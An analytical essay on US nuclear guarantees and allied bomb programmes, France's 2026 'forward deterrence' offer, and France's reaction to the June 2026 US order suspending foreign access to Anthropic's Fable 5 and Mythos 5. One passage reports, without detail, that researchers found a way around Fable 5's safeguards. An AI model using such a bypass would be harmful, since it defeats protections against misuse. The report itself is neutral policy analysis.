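The finding on stationed weapons has the same weakness. In *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser found that states stationed nuclear weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and project military power, and that preventing proliferation played little part. If the weapons went to the allies in most danger, they may have deterred attacks even though hosts were attacked about as often as other countries.

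### West Germany

Case studies can show a government's reasons in more detail, though historians still disagree about those reasons. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 with American troops on its soil. Adenauer later told Kennedy that West Germany's 1954 promise not to make nuclear weapons on its territory was legally binding only as long as circumstances stayed the same.

The Eisenhower administration was relying more on nuclear weapons, partly to save money on soldiers. In 1955 a NATO exercise called Carte Blanche simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties. On 13 July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". That autumn he predicted that American troops would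 leave Germany within four years. In October he moved Franz Josef Strauss from the ministry of atomic affairs to the ministry of defence. West Germany later joined the project with France and Italy that de Gaulle ended in 1958.

This sequence supports Lanoszka's argument about troops. The reported cut was only a rumour as far as Europe was concerned, and Eisenhower privately ruled out withdrawing divisions because the effect on Adenauer would be "unacceptably damaging". But the Suez crisis and the Soviet attack on Hungary also gave cause for alarm later that year, before the three governments signed anything.

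After 1958 West Germany made no further attempt to build a bomb. It developed a large civilian nuclear industry, supported the multilateral force and delayed signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years West Germany's power plants could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

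Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a promise of protection may not have been enough to restrain West Germany, and that the United States also had to threaten it with military abandonment. According to Lanoszka, Gerzhoy's case depends on a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat in the West German parliament. Rostow said that if West Germany rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and go through a period in which it "might well be destroyed".

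Lanoszka doubts that this threat was decisive. The West German government had already ruled out a bomb of its own. Barzel apparently left the threat out of his report to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, who never signed the treaty anyway.

American economic pressure had not worked well either. Washington wanted West Germany to offset the cost of American troops by buying American arms, but in the first year of the 1964 agreement West Germany paid only $267 million of $1.14 billion. American officials could have threatened to withdraw the troops, but this would have revived the fear that had led West Germany towards a bomb in the first place.

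The American and Soviet governments made concessions instead. They limited the treaty to twenty-five years and let European inspectors carry out the checks. Willy Brandt signed on 28 November 1969, about a month after he became chancellor. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and Soviet-bloc governments would not take this policy seriously unless West Germany signed.

Lanoszka makes a good case that Rostow's threat was not important, but the documents he cites support a milder version of Gerzhoy's argument. Brandt warned that if West Germany stayed outside the treaty, nobody would be prepared to defend it. His adviser Egon Bahr wrote in 1968 that the country could not risk straining relations with "our protector, the United States". Both men expected that refusing to join would put West Germany's protection at risk, whether or not an American official said so.

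### South Korea

South Korea had an alliance treaty with the United States and hosted American troops and tactical nuclear weapons. In 1970 the Nixon administration, which wanted its Asian allies to do more for their own defence, openly sought to withdraw some of the troops after barely consulting the South Korean government. South Korea explored developing nuclear weapons and then began a secret programme.

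Baillie (2018) argues that an ally under serious threat judges an American guarantee by the protector's capability, interests and resolve. In South Korea's case, capability was hardly the problem because the American nuclear weapons were still there, but the government could no longer be sure how long American soldiers would stay.

American officials discovered the programme and, between 1974 and 1976, pressed South Korea to cancel it and ratify the NPT. Lanoszka thinks the pressure worked partly because South Korea depended on the United States for much more than defence. The programme was also still primitive, which made it easier to stop.

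Jimmy Carter then became president after campaigning to withdraw all American ground forces from South Korea. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could prevent a weapons programme by offering the same "nuclear umbrella policy" it gave Japan. The ambassador thought this made no sense, because the policy already covered South Korea, and he complained of ignorance at senior levels of the government. But South Koreans who had just heard that the troops were leaving might reasonably have wondered whether the United States would still defend them. Carter eventually dropped the plan. South Korea never acquired a bomb, although it continued to violate international inspection rules into the early 1980s.

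Bleek and Lorber use South Korea to support their conclusion that guarantees reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. Lanoszka uses it to argue that preventing an ally's interest in a bomb is easier than ending it. Both readings fit the events, since South Korea's interest grew when the American guarantee looked weaker. But it is hard to say what ended that interest, because the United States both pressured South Korea and later kept its troops there.

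### Power, politics and states without a promise

Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to get a bomb. It is willing if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers. It has the opportunity if it is powerful enough compared with the states that might stop it. They find that the only states to have decided that a bomb was essential to their security were very powerful, or were weak and lacked ironclad guarantees.

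South Korea fits this theory fairly well, since it had reason to want a bomb but was too dependent to finish one. France fits less well, because its programme began before French leaders had much reason to doubt the American guarantee. It is also hard to tell in advance which guarantees are reliable, and if a protected state builds a bomb, one can always conclude afterwards that it did not trust its protector. Lanoszka makes a similar complaint about theories based on fear of abandonment, and he focuses instead on troops, which researchers can check. But the French programme does not fit his theory well either, because it was well under way before the report that alarmed Adenauer.

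Pelopidas, who co-wrote *Unfit for purpose*, doubts that American guarantees restrained anyone. Some of Lanoszka's evidence supports this doubt. Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia all worked on nuclear weapons and gave them up without a protection treaty with either superpower. Norway, which did have an American guarantee, held back largely because of domestic politics. Australia tried to acquire nuclear weapons and cancelled the project when the Labor Party came to power.

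A state can therefore stop seeking its own weapons without a guarantee, but guarantees may still have stopped some states. Sweden and Switzerland bordered NATO members and may have expected some benefit from the alliance without joining it. Protection can also help domestic opponents of a bomb. Norwegian politicians who opposed one would have found the argument harder to win if Norway had faced the Soviet Union alone.

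### What specialists in allied countries think now

In a survey published in 2025, 110 officials and foreign-policy specialists from sixteen non-nuclear European NATO countries rated their support for a national bomb from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). They then rated it again under several hypothetical conditions.

| Condition | Average support |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Their country doubles its defence spending over five years | 2.06 |
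| The United States will defend their country only if it spends more | 2.18 |
| The United States refuses to defend their country, or withdraws its troops | 2.35 |

Support for a bomb rose most when the United States abandoned the country outright, but the average respondent still opposed one. Nearly half named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not seeking a bomb.

These answers also bear on the dispute about West Germany. Lanoszka asks how a threat of abandonment could end an interest in nuclear weapons that fear of abandonment had started. One explanation is that a conditional threat gives the ally a way to keep its protection. In the survey, such a threat raised support for a bomb less than outright abandonment did. But that threat was about defence spending, whereas Rostow's was about nuclear weapons.

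The survey's sample was small and did not represent European specialists as a whole, and some respondents may have exaggerated their interest in a bomb to discourage the Americans from leaving. In a separate 2024 survey of South Korean specialists, 53% opposed a national bomb, but a majority said they would support one if an "America First" policy that denigrated allies and pulled back from them returned to the White House. Respondents in both surveys answered before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and might answer differently now.

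More protection does not always reassure people. Sorg found that hosting foreign troops and nuclear weapons made citizens feel less need for defence but did not necessarily make them feel protected. In an experiment with British respondents, a credible American guarantee increased support for investing in Britain's own nuclear forces, because people feared the guarantee would draw Britain into an American war.

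### How France differed from the allies that stopped

France, West Germany and South Korea all had a treaty with the United States, faced enemies with much larger armies or nuclear-armed backers, and doubted that the United States would stand by them. France and West Germany also wanted a higher rank in NATO. Doubt about American promises can help explain why all three took an interest in nuclear weapons, but it does not explain why only France went on to build them.

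| | France | West Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Behind West Germany | On the border with the Soviet bloc | On the border with North Korea |
| Earlier promise not to build | None | 1954, for its own territory | None before it ratified the NPT |
| What Washington could withhold | Uranium, computers and technical help | Troops, and support within the alliance | Troops, trade and nuclear technology |
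| Progress when American pressure was greatest | Bomb tested, bombers on order | A civilian industry but no weapons programme | A primitive secret programme |
| Result | Bomb tested in 1960 | NPT signed in 1969 | Programme cancelled by 1976 |

The largest difference between France and South Korea was how much harm American pressure could do. Washington could not stop protecting France while American troops were defending West Germany, and its refusals to sell France computers and uranium only slowed the French programme. South Korea relied much more on American supplies and had far less industry of its own.

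France also met less opposition from other states than West Germany did. Soviet, Polish and East German leaders campaigned against West German access to nuclear weapons, and many Western governments disliked the idea too. The Soviet government cited articles of the United Nations Charter to claim a right to intervene in West Germany. It could not claim the same right against France, which had been on the winning side in 1945.

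Timing also helped France, which tested its first bomb eight years before the NPT existed. The treaty recognises states that had tested one before 1967 as nuclear powers, so France could join in 1992 and keep its weapons. South Korea began its programme after the treaty was in place, when the American government was looking for a chance to show that it would enforce the new rules.

West Germany is the closer comparison, because by the late 1960s it had the money and industry to build a bomb. It had also resisted American demands for payment. But if American troops had left, it would have faced the Soviet army at its own border, perhaps before its first weapon was ready. When France tested its bomb, American troops were still in West Germany, and the United States had no realistic plan to withdraw them.

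## Can France offer a guarantee of the kind it doubted?

In 1961 Kennedy asked de Gaulle how France would convince the Germans that it would use its nuclear weapons in the common cause. For decades little depended on the answer, because the Germans preferred to rely on the United States. French presidents since François Mitterrand have invited neighbours to work with France on deterrence, according to a magazine column republished by the Hindustan Times, but the neighbours feared a scheme to undermine the American commitment. When President Emmanuel Macron made the offer in 2020, the German government did not respond. By 2026, with Russia four years into its war in Ukraine and Donald Trump back in the White House, Germany wanted to talk with France about deterrence.

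### The speech at Île Longue

Macron set out a new offer on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the base in Brittany for France's missile submarines. In the speech (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*), he said he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and that France would no longer publish figures for its arsenal. His two main reasons were that adversaries were improving their missile defences and that several of them might act together. *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, Astrid Chevreuil's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the arsenal at about 290 warheads and calls the increase the first since 1992.

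It is unclear how much the increase has to do with France's allies. Fayet (2026) writes in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* that French officials have always denied any link between the size of the arsenal and its European role, but she suspects that reassuring allies played a part. Chevreuil is more definite, and thinks the French government concluded that allies used to American ideas about deterrence would want to see larger numbers. If she is right, keeping the new total secret makes it harder for those allies to judge what they have gained.

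Macron also announced "forward deterrence" (*dissuasion avancée*), which France would introduce in stages. Allies could join French nuclear exercises and support them with conventional forces. French nuclear forces could signal to an adversary from beyond France's borders, for example by flying over an ally's territory. France could also temporarily deploy parts of its strategic air forces on allied soil.

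Macron said these deployments would spread French aircraft across Europe like an archipelago and complicate an enemy's calculations. This dispersal would protect France as well as its partners. France's land-based nuclear aircraft operate mainly from three bases, where, like the Mirages of the 1960s, they would be easier to destroy than on airfields scattered across the continent.

France might send an armed Rafale, its nuclear-capable fighter, to an allied base during a crisis, but it does not plan to store warheads there permanently or hand over any part of the chain of command. Fayet, who interviewed French officials, says several newspapers misread this as a plan to station nuclear weapons abroad.

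### What France shares and what it keeps

France holds joint exercises, shares some intelligence, and discusses threats and how a war might escalate, but it alone plans for the use of its nuclear weapons, decides whether to use them and would carry out a strike. The president alone also defines the "vital interests" that the weapons protect. Macron said these interests extend beyond France's borders, but no French president has said exactly how far.

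He also said there would be no guarantee "in the strict sense". He argued that a rigid promise would be unwise because it would lower the threshold for nuclear war and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. He added that other nuclear alliances, even those with plans and procedures, do not offer a strict guarantee either. He was right about the text of the North Atlantic Treaty, but American governments have backed their promise with troops and warheads in Europe. France is bound by the same treaty and is now adding visits and consultations.

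France has come closest to a public promise in the Northwood Declaration, which it signed with Britain in July 2025. The two governments said that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both of them, but they did not say the response would be nuclear.

Joining the scheme does not put a country on a list of protected states. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' official brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française* says that France's vital interests in Europe may extend to countries outside the scheme, because there can be no "two-speed" Europe. This suits Germany, which did not want some parts of Europe to be safer than others. It also means that a partner cannot point to any protection that a non-partner lacks. In an exchange published by the Robert Schuman Foundation, one participant was convinced that French deterrence works for Europe but wondered what the new concept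 would mean in practice.

### French aircraft and American bombs

NATO still follows the dual-key practice of the Cold War. Germany hosts American bombs and has aircraft that could deliver them if the American president authorised it (Defense News, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*, 2026). Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Turkey also host American bombs.

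| Arrangement | Owns the delivery vehicle | Holds the warhead | Orders use | Can block use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO nuclear sharing in Germany | Germany | The United States | The American president | The United States; Germany, by keeping its aircraft on the ground |
| French forward deterrence | France | France | The French president | France |

A German government can stop German pilots from dropping an American bomb, though it cannot stop the United States from using its other weapons. It could not veto a strike by a French Rafale based in Germany. It could presumably refuse to let the aircraft land, as de Gaulle refused American bombs in 1959, or withdraw its own fighters from the escort. But sending the French aircraft away would only change where a French strike started.

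The two arrangements also differ in how allies discuss nuclear policy. NATO members do so in the Nuclear Planning Group, which France has never joined. France is instead setting up a separate steering group with each partner. The French president and the German chancellor chair the group with Germany, and their foreign and defence ministries take part. According to their July declaration, published by the German government (Bundesregierung, 2026), the group's confidential consultations will focus on how conventional forces, long-range missiles and missile defence fit with nuclear deterrence. Germany will have a say in how the two countries might manage a war before it becomes nuclear, but not in whether France uses nuclear weapons.

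In return, Macron wants partners to help build the missile early-warning systems, better air defence and long-range conventional missiles that Europe lacks. He called this a fair division of effort from which France would clearly gain. But when Fayet wrote in April, the European project for long-range missiles had produced little beyond letters of intent, and the Franco-German early-warning project had barely begun.

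### What the partners want

Macron named eight partners in March: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. Norway joined in May and Finland in September.

Germany has been the most careful to say that it is not replacing the United States. *Germany and nuclear deterrence* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz confirmed before the speech that any arrangement was to complement NATO's nuclear sharing and respect Germany's obligations under international law. On the day of the speech, he and Macron said their cooperation "will add to, not substitute for" NATO's nuclear deterrence, according to Defense News' *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (2026). Merz repeated the point in July and said Germany would continue to uphold NATO's nuclear sharing.

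Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, was more enthusiastic, writing that Poland and its friends were arming together to keep their enemies from attacking, according to Breaking Defense's *Macron calls to increase French nuclear arsenal* (2026). The strategist Olivier Zajec told French deputies in April that some Polish commentators had also raised the idea of a Polish bomb, which he regarded as political fiction for now, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 43* (2026). He said that Belgians saw the French offer as a realistic complement to NATO, and that he had found official support in Germany but also worries about becoming dependent on Paris.

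Since the summer, the partners have begun to train together. On 16 July, two Rafales and two German Eurofighters practised refuelling from a French tanker. The next day, Macron said a German air base had hosted a nuclear-capable Rafale for the first time. Merz announced German conventional forces would take part in a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. Belgium's steering group first met on 25 September and the Dutch one on 14 October.

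On 20 and 21 October British Typhoons escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike over the Mediterranean, according to *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow*, an article on the Polish defence news site Defence24. Traditionally, French crews had flown these exercises with only French escorts. In November Rafales from France's strategic air forces trained with Swedish Gripens in northern Sweden, without nuclear weapons. The analyst Etienne Marcuz, quoted in Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces. Who is next?*, counted this as the third such exercise, after one with Germany in July and one with Britain in October, though by his count Germany had apparently not yet joined a nuclear exercise.

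Marcuz also pointed out that aircraft based in Sweden could reach targets deep in the Russian Arctic, and that France could plan smaller raids without refuelling in the air. The Swedish Gripens had taken part in NATO's own nuclear exercise a month earlier, so Sweden, like Germany, was working with both arrangements.

### Is a nearer protector more believable?

Macron's case for the French promise rests largely on geography. He asked whether anything could threaten the survival of France's closest partners without affecting France's own vital interests. Fayet contrasts France with the United States in Ifri's *France has a new nuclear doctrine of 'forward deterrence' for Europe*, writing that France's vital interests are rooted in the continent it belongs to. De Gaulle told Kennedy much the same when he compared the width of the Rhine with that of the Atlantic. The argument is stronger now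 because European integration has tied France's economy and politics far more closely to those of its neighbours.

But it weakens with distance. A Russian army in Belgium would immediately endanger France, while one that had seized an Estonian border town would not. The question in the magazine column is why anyone should believe that a French president would lose Paris to save Berlin, Helsinki or Tallinn. The allies that most need protection from Russia are generally the farthest from France, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not yet among the partners.

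France's small arsenal makes the problem worse. During the Cold War, the column argues, Americans could hope to save Paris without losing New York, because their missiles might destroy much of the enemy's nuclear force first. France has too few weapons to do this, and its doctrine rules out trying. A French president who started a nuclear war for an ally would have to expect France to be destroyed. Adding warheads would help more of them get through Russian defences, but it would not protect French cities from retaliation.

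French doctrine allows the president to order a single nuclear strike as a warning, which France would not repeat, before attacking Russian cities. A president seems more likely to do this for an ally than to attack cities straight away. But if Russia answered with its own nuclear strike, the president would still have to decide whether to attack Russian cities, with even less time.

France also has fewer soldiers to put at risk. Chevreuil observes that the United States has made its promise believable by keeping large forces on allied soil, and that France lacks the troops to do the same. If Lanoszka is right that allies judge a nuclear promise mainly by the conventional forces behind it, a few visiting French aircraft will not reassure them much.

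The French presidential election in April 2027 adds another uncertainty, because Macron cannot stand again and Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Rally may win. According to the column, his advisers wrote the speech to be "National Rally-proof", and Le Pen welcomed its emphasis on sovereignty. Fayet found that parties on the far right and far left held back from opposing it head-on. But a party can agree that France should keep its own weapons without agreeing to risk a nuclear war for Finland. Because Macron kept the decision entirely in the president's hands, a successor could make the offer worthless by appearing unwilling to act on it, without breaking a treaty.

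The American guarantee also depends on one person's will, so Europeans who doubt Trump may reasonably want Russia to have a second president to worry about. General Jean-Marc Vigilant, a former director of the French War College, considers French independence an advantage for Europeans because Russia and the United States could not bargain away a force outside NATO's planning (*The Role of French Nuclear Deterrence*, 2026). This is close to Beaufre's old argument for several centres of decision.

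Germany wants the French offer as an addition to the American guarantee, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by conquering Germany. A 5% chance of American retaliation that would do 100 in damage gives an expected damage of 5. A 10% chance of French retaliation that would do 40 adds 4, and the total of 9 is too little to deter the attack. If forward deterrence raised the chance of French retaliation to 15%, France would add 6 instead, and the total of 11 would be enough. Without the Americans, that chance would have to be above 25%. A new French president who seemed less committed could undo the gain even if the arsenal stayed the same.

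The French promise therefore probably has some value to Germany while the American one lasts, and less to countries farther east. If the American promise ended, the French one would be a poor replacement for Germany and for those countries.

### Refusing a veto and refusing to share one

De Gaulle would not accept American bombs on French soil unless France controlled them, yet Macron is offering to send French nuclear aircraft to countries that will have no control over the weapons they carry. France does not even need a supplier veto over its partners, because it is giving them nothing they could use without it.

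A French government can defend both positions on the principle that a state must decide alone on matters of its own survival. If Germany could block a French strike, Russia might hope to stop France by frightening the German government. If Germany could order one, it could expose France to destruction. Macron also argued that the French constitution gives the decision to a president who answers to the French people.

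But Germany's survival would be at stake too, so de Gaulle's principle would lead to a German bomb, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids and France does not want. Macron presented forward deterrence partly as a way to keep other Europeans from seeking their own weapons. France is now in Kennedy's position, asking non-nuclear allies to accept a dependence that it refused for itself.

In one respect France is offering its allies less than Kennedy offered de Gaulle. Kennedy promised to consult France before any nuclear use except in an extreme emergency. Macron said France would take its allies' interests into account, but he did not promise to consult them first. A country that hosted French aircraft in a crisis might become a target because of a decision it had no part in, as de Gaulle had feared would happen to France if it hosted American bombs.

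Partners can accept these terms because they keep what they already have. Germany still hosts the American bombs and can refuse to let its aircraft carry them. If the United States withdrew those bombs, Germany would lose its only direct say in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and France has ruled out giving it another.

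## What did France do when Washington cut off AI models in June 2026?

France decides how its neighbours can take part in its nuclear deterrence, but in advanced AI it is mostly a customer. French users reach the leading American models on servers run by the supplier, so the supplier or its government can cut off their access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

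### The order and its reversal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong protections against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer protections and is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The main dates come from two company announcements, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

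- 9 June: Anthropic released both models.
- 12 June: the order reached the company at 5:21 in the afternoon, Eastern Time. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.
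- 26 June: the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
- 30 June: the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

The order lasted 18 days. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June, according to Fortune (2026). Around 100 American organisations regained access on 26 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

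IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks in its models, report malicious activity to federal officials, and coordinate with the government on release procedures for current and future models. French users therefore got Fable 5 back on the same terms as before, but the American government now had more say over when they would get its successors.

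### Why the American government acted

The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, so the fullest account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which was contesting them. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that weaker models already on the market could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a legal process with clear and transparent rules. It also trained an additional safeguard against the reported method.

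The stated concern does not explain why the order applied only to foreigners, since an American could misuse the model in the same way. The reason may be that the department used export controls, which govern what foreigners may receive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to advanced models.

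Some American observers suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company insisted on limits to the Pentagon's use of them for surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued on X that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

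If Washington was only punishing Anthropic, a French ministry or laboratory could protect itself by buying from another American company. If the government meant to hold back powerful models in general, every American supplier carried the same risk. The second explanation gained support within weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, even though OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. According to NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5*, Marc Andreessen, an investor who advises the administration, described it as torn between spreading American AI around the world and keeping the strongest models at home. He favoured spreading them and thought his side was losing.

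### When foreign partners got Mythos 5 back

Organisations outside the United States did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5 when the controls were lifted. In late May, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access. On 1 July the European Commission said the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

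Two weeks later, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the company had begun supplying Mythos 5 to organisations abroad and was still coordinating with the American government on further partners. The spokesperson named no organisation or country. Seers found in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the large British banks still had no date for access, although the London branches of some American banks already had it.

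ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, but according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The export order only partly caused the delay, because Anthropic and the EU had also argued for months about the type and scope of access. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave ENISA its most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*.

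Foreign organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 in the first half of July, and an official EU body received it more than two months after the first American organisations. Allied governments that wanted the model to protect their own networks had to wait while the supplier and its government worked through a list.

### No agreement to break

When the United States removed its warheads from French units in Germany in 1966, it had a signed agreement with France that it could say had lapsed. In June 2026 French users were only customers of an American company. France and the United States had no arrangement for jointly controlling access to these models, so the export order did not breach one. The episode is therefore good evidence about dependence on a foreign supplier, but weak evidence about whether a government would honour a promise to share control.

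The cutoff settled a long argument among French critics of dependence on the United States about whether Washington would ever do this. Bernard Benhamou, who heads a French institute on digital sovereignty, told the Senate's television channel that many people had said the Americans would never dare. "Today we know that they can do it," he said in Public Sénat's *Anthropic*. He called the French "collateral victims" of a conflict they had not started. Everyone can see when a government withdraws a commercial AI model, but de Gaulle never had such direct evidence about the American nuclear guarantee.

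The direct harm was probably small. IO+ writes that many European institutions had built the two models into their research and fell behind American colleagues during the blackout. But Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, so institutions had little time to build anything around them, and Americans lost Fable 5 for as long as Europeans did. Only the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June had an advantage over foreign ones. French users could also keep using Anthropic's older models. Philippe Baptiste, the French research minister, warned that such a "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and other advanced sciences. His warning makes more sense as a forecast, since a longer cut-off of a model that laboratories had used for years would do much more damage.

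### The reaction across the parties

Within two days, French leaders from the far left to the far right, who were preparing for the presidential election of April 2027, had condemned the decision. Primaonline's *Ai. In Francia c'è convergenza politica e si punta a piattaforma sovrana* (2026), an Italian report, describes their agreement as total. Jordan Bardella of the National Rally called for more support for Mistral, France's leading developer of AI models. Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the radical left said the order proved that independence was urgent. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister from Macron's party, compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that carries much of the world's oil.

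Bruno Retailleau, the candidate of Les Républicains, the party that descends from de Gaulle's movement, said that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. He said France should "do with AI what we did with nuclear" and treat it as part of its sovereignty. He may not have been thinking of the *force de frappe*, since *le nucléaire* can mean power stations as well as weapons, and he listed nuclear electricity among France's advantages.

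The leaders agreed less than it seemed, because they meant different things by independence. According to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*, the Socialist leader, Olivier Faure, wanted "a real European power". Edouard Philippe, another former prime minister, wanted Europe to favour its own suppliers and simplify rules that he thought helped large American companies. Mélenchon's party asked for United Nations negotiations on regulating AI. Retailleau wanted the state to buy from French companies, but also told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he was welcome in Paris. An Anthropic office in Paris would not have helped in June, because the order applied to the company's foreign users and employees wherever they were.

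In RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026), Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, said on 15 June that the suspension would let Europe reduce its technological dependence.

### Lecornu's announcements of 16 June

Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu responded in a video four days after the order. He said France could not accept "new strategic dependencies in the digital realm" or rely on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access to AI. According to Modern Ghana, a news site that carried agency reports of the speech, he announced three main measures. The government would invest another €655 million of public money in AI. The domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would stop using software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. One million of France's 2.6 million civil servants would get a chatbot called the Assistant, which runs on Mistral's models.

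Much of this was under way before the cut-off. The DGSI had used Palantir for about ten years. Euronews (2026) reports that Palantir's replacement, the French company ChapsVision, had already won a first DGSI contract in 2024. According to Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS*, ChapsVision said it had now won the relevant part of an existing procurement programme. The DGSI could not have chosen a new data system in four days. Washington had not restricted Palantir's software, so Lecornu was applying to Palantir a lesson learned from another American supplier.

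Ten thousand civil servants had already tried the Assistant. The government hoped it would discourage staff from using unapproved AI tools, which would have been a reason to introduce it even if Washington had done nothing. The government expected installation to cost around €700,000, or about 70 cents per user. At that price the Assistant could help with paperwork, but it could not replace Mythos 5.

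Lecornu also spoke on the eve of VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris where French ministers could be expected to announce something about AI. Two days later the government presented 28 new AI projects that would receive public money. They came from a call for proposals that opened in September 2025, according to *France 2030* (2026), a government press release from the Direction générale des Entreprises.

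| Measure | Before 12 June | Announced after 12 June | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing Palantir at the DGSI | ChapsVision had a DGSI contract from 2024 | The DGSI will end its Palantir contract | Probably during 2027 |
| Public investment | France 2030, a state investment programme, already funded AI | €655 million more through the same programme | Spending runs to 2030 |
| The Assistant | Trial with 10,000 civil servants | Extension to one million | Talks with unions were to open that week |
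| 28 AI projects | Call for proposals open from September 2025 | Winners named on 18 June | Projects chosen, with the work still to do |

The €655 million is the most plausible response to the order, but a government rarely finds such a sum in four days, and the cut-off may have affected the wording and timing more than the amount. The cut-off clearly changed the argument, because Lecornu could now defend measures that had several motives by pointing to an event everyone had just seen. The Suez crisis gave supporters of a French bomb a similar argument in 1956, although Mollet's government then went well beyond existing plans.

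### How large was the commitment?

The new money runs to 2030, according to ICT Business' *France Scraps AI Deal with Palantir in Sovereignty Push*, so it comes to roughly €145 million a year. That is about 0.005% of French national income, which is now around €3 trillion a year. The nuclear force took around 1% of national income by the end of the 1960s, about two hundred times that share. The government's budget was far too small to match Retailleau's comparison with the nuclear effort.

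The comparison is a little unfair, because the €655 million came on top of other funds. In April, before the cut-off, a rejected amendment to the military budget, *Amendement N°731 (Rect)* (Cormier-Bouligeon, 2026), referred to €2 billion for defence AI and sought to reserve €500 million of it for AI that helps commanders. Private companies also pay for much of AI, whereas the state paid for the bomb. The government presented €109 billion of AI investment at a Paris summit in February 2025.

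Antoine Valentin, a member of the National Assembly, cited both funding figures in a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, and set them against criticisms that France's Court of Auditors had made of the national AI strategy in November 2025.

The break with Palantir was also slower than the headlines suggested. The day after Lecornu's video, Economy Minister Roland Lescure said the change would probably come during 2027 and that there were technical details to examine. Palantir said its contract remained "fully in force", according to *France Moves to Replace Palantir at Domestic Intelligence Agency*, a news aggregator's summary on Particle.news. French officials said the American software would keep running until ChapsVision's was ready. This is a reasonable way to leave a supplier, and France had done much the same when it ran its first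 submarine reactor on American uranium. But on the minister's timetable, the DGSI would still depend on Palantir in December 2026.

### Arcadia and the trouble with a French solution

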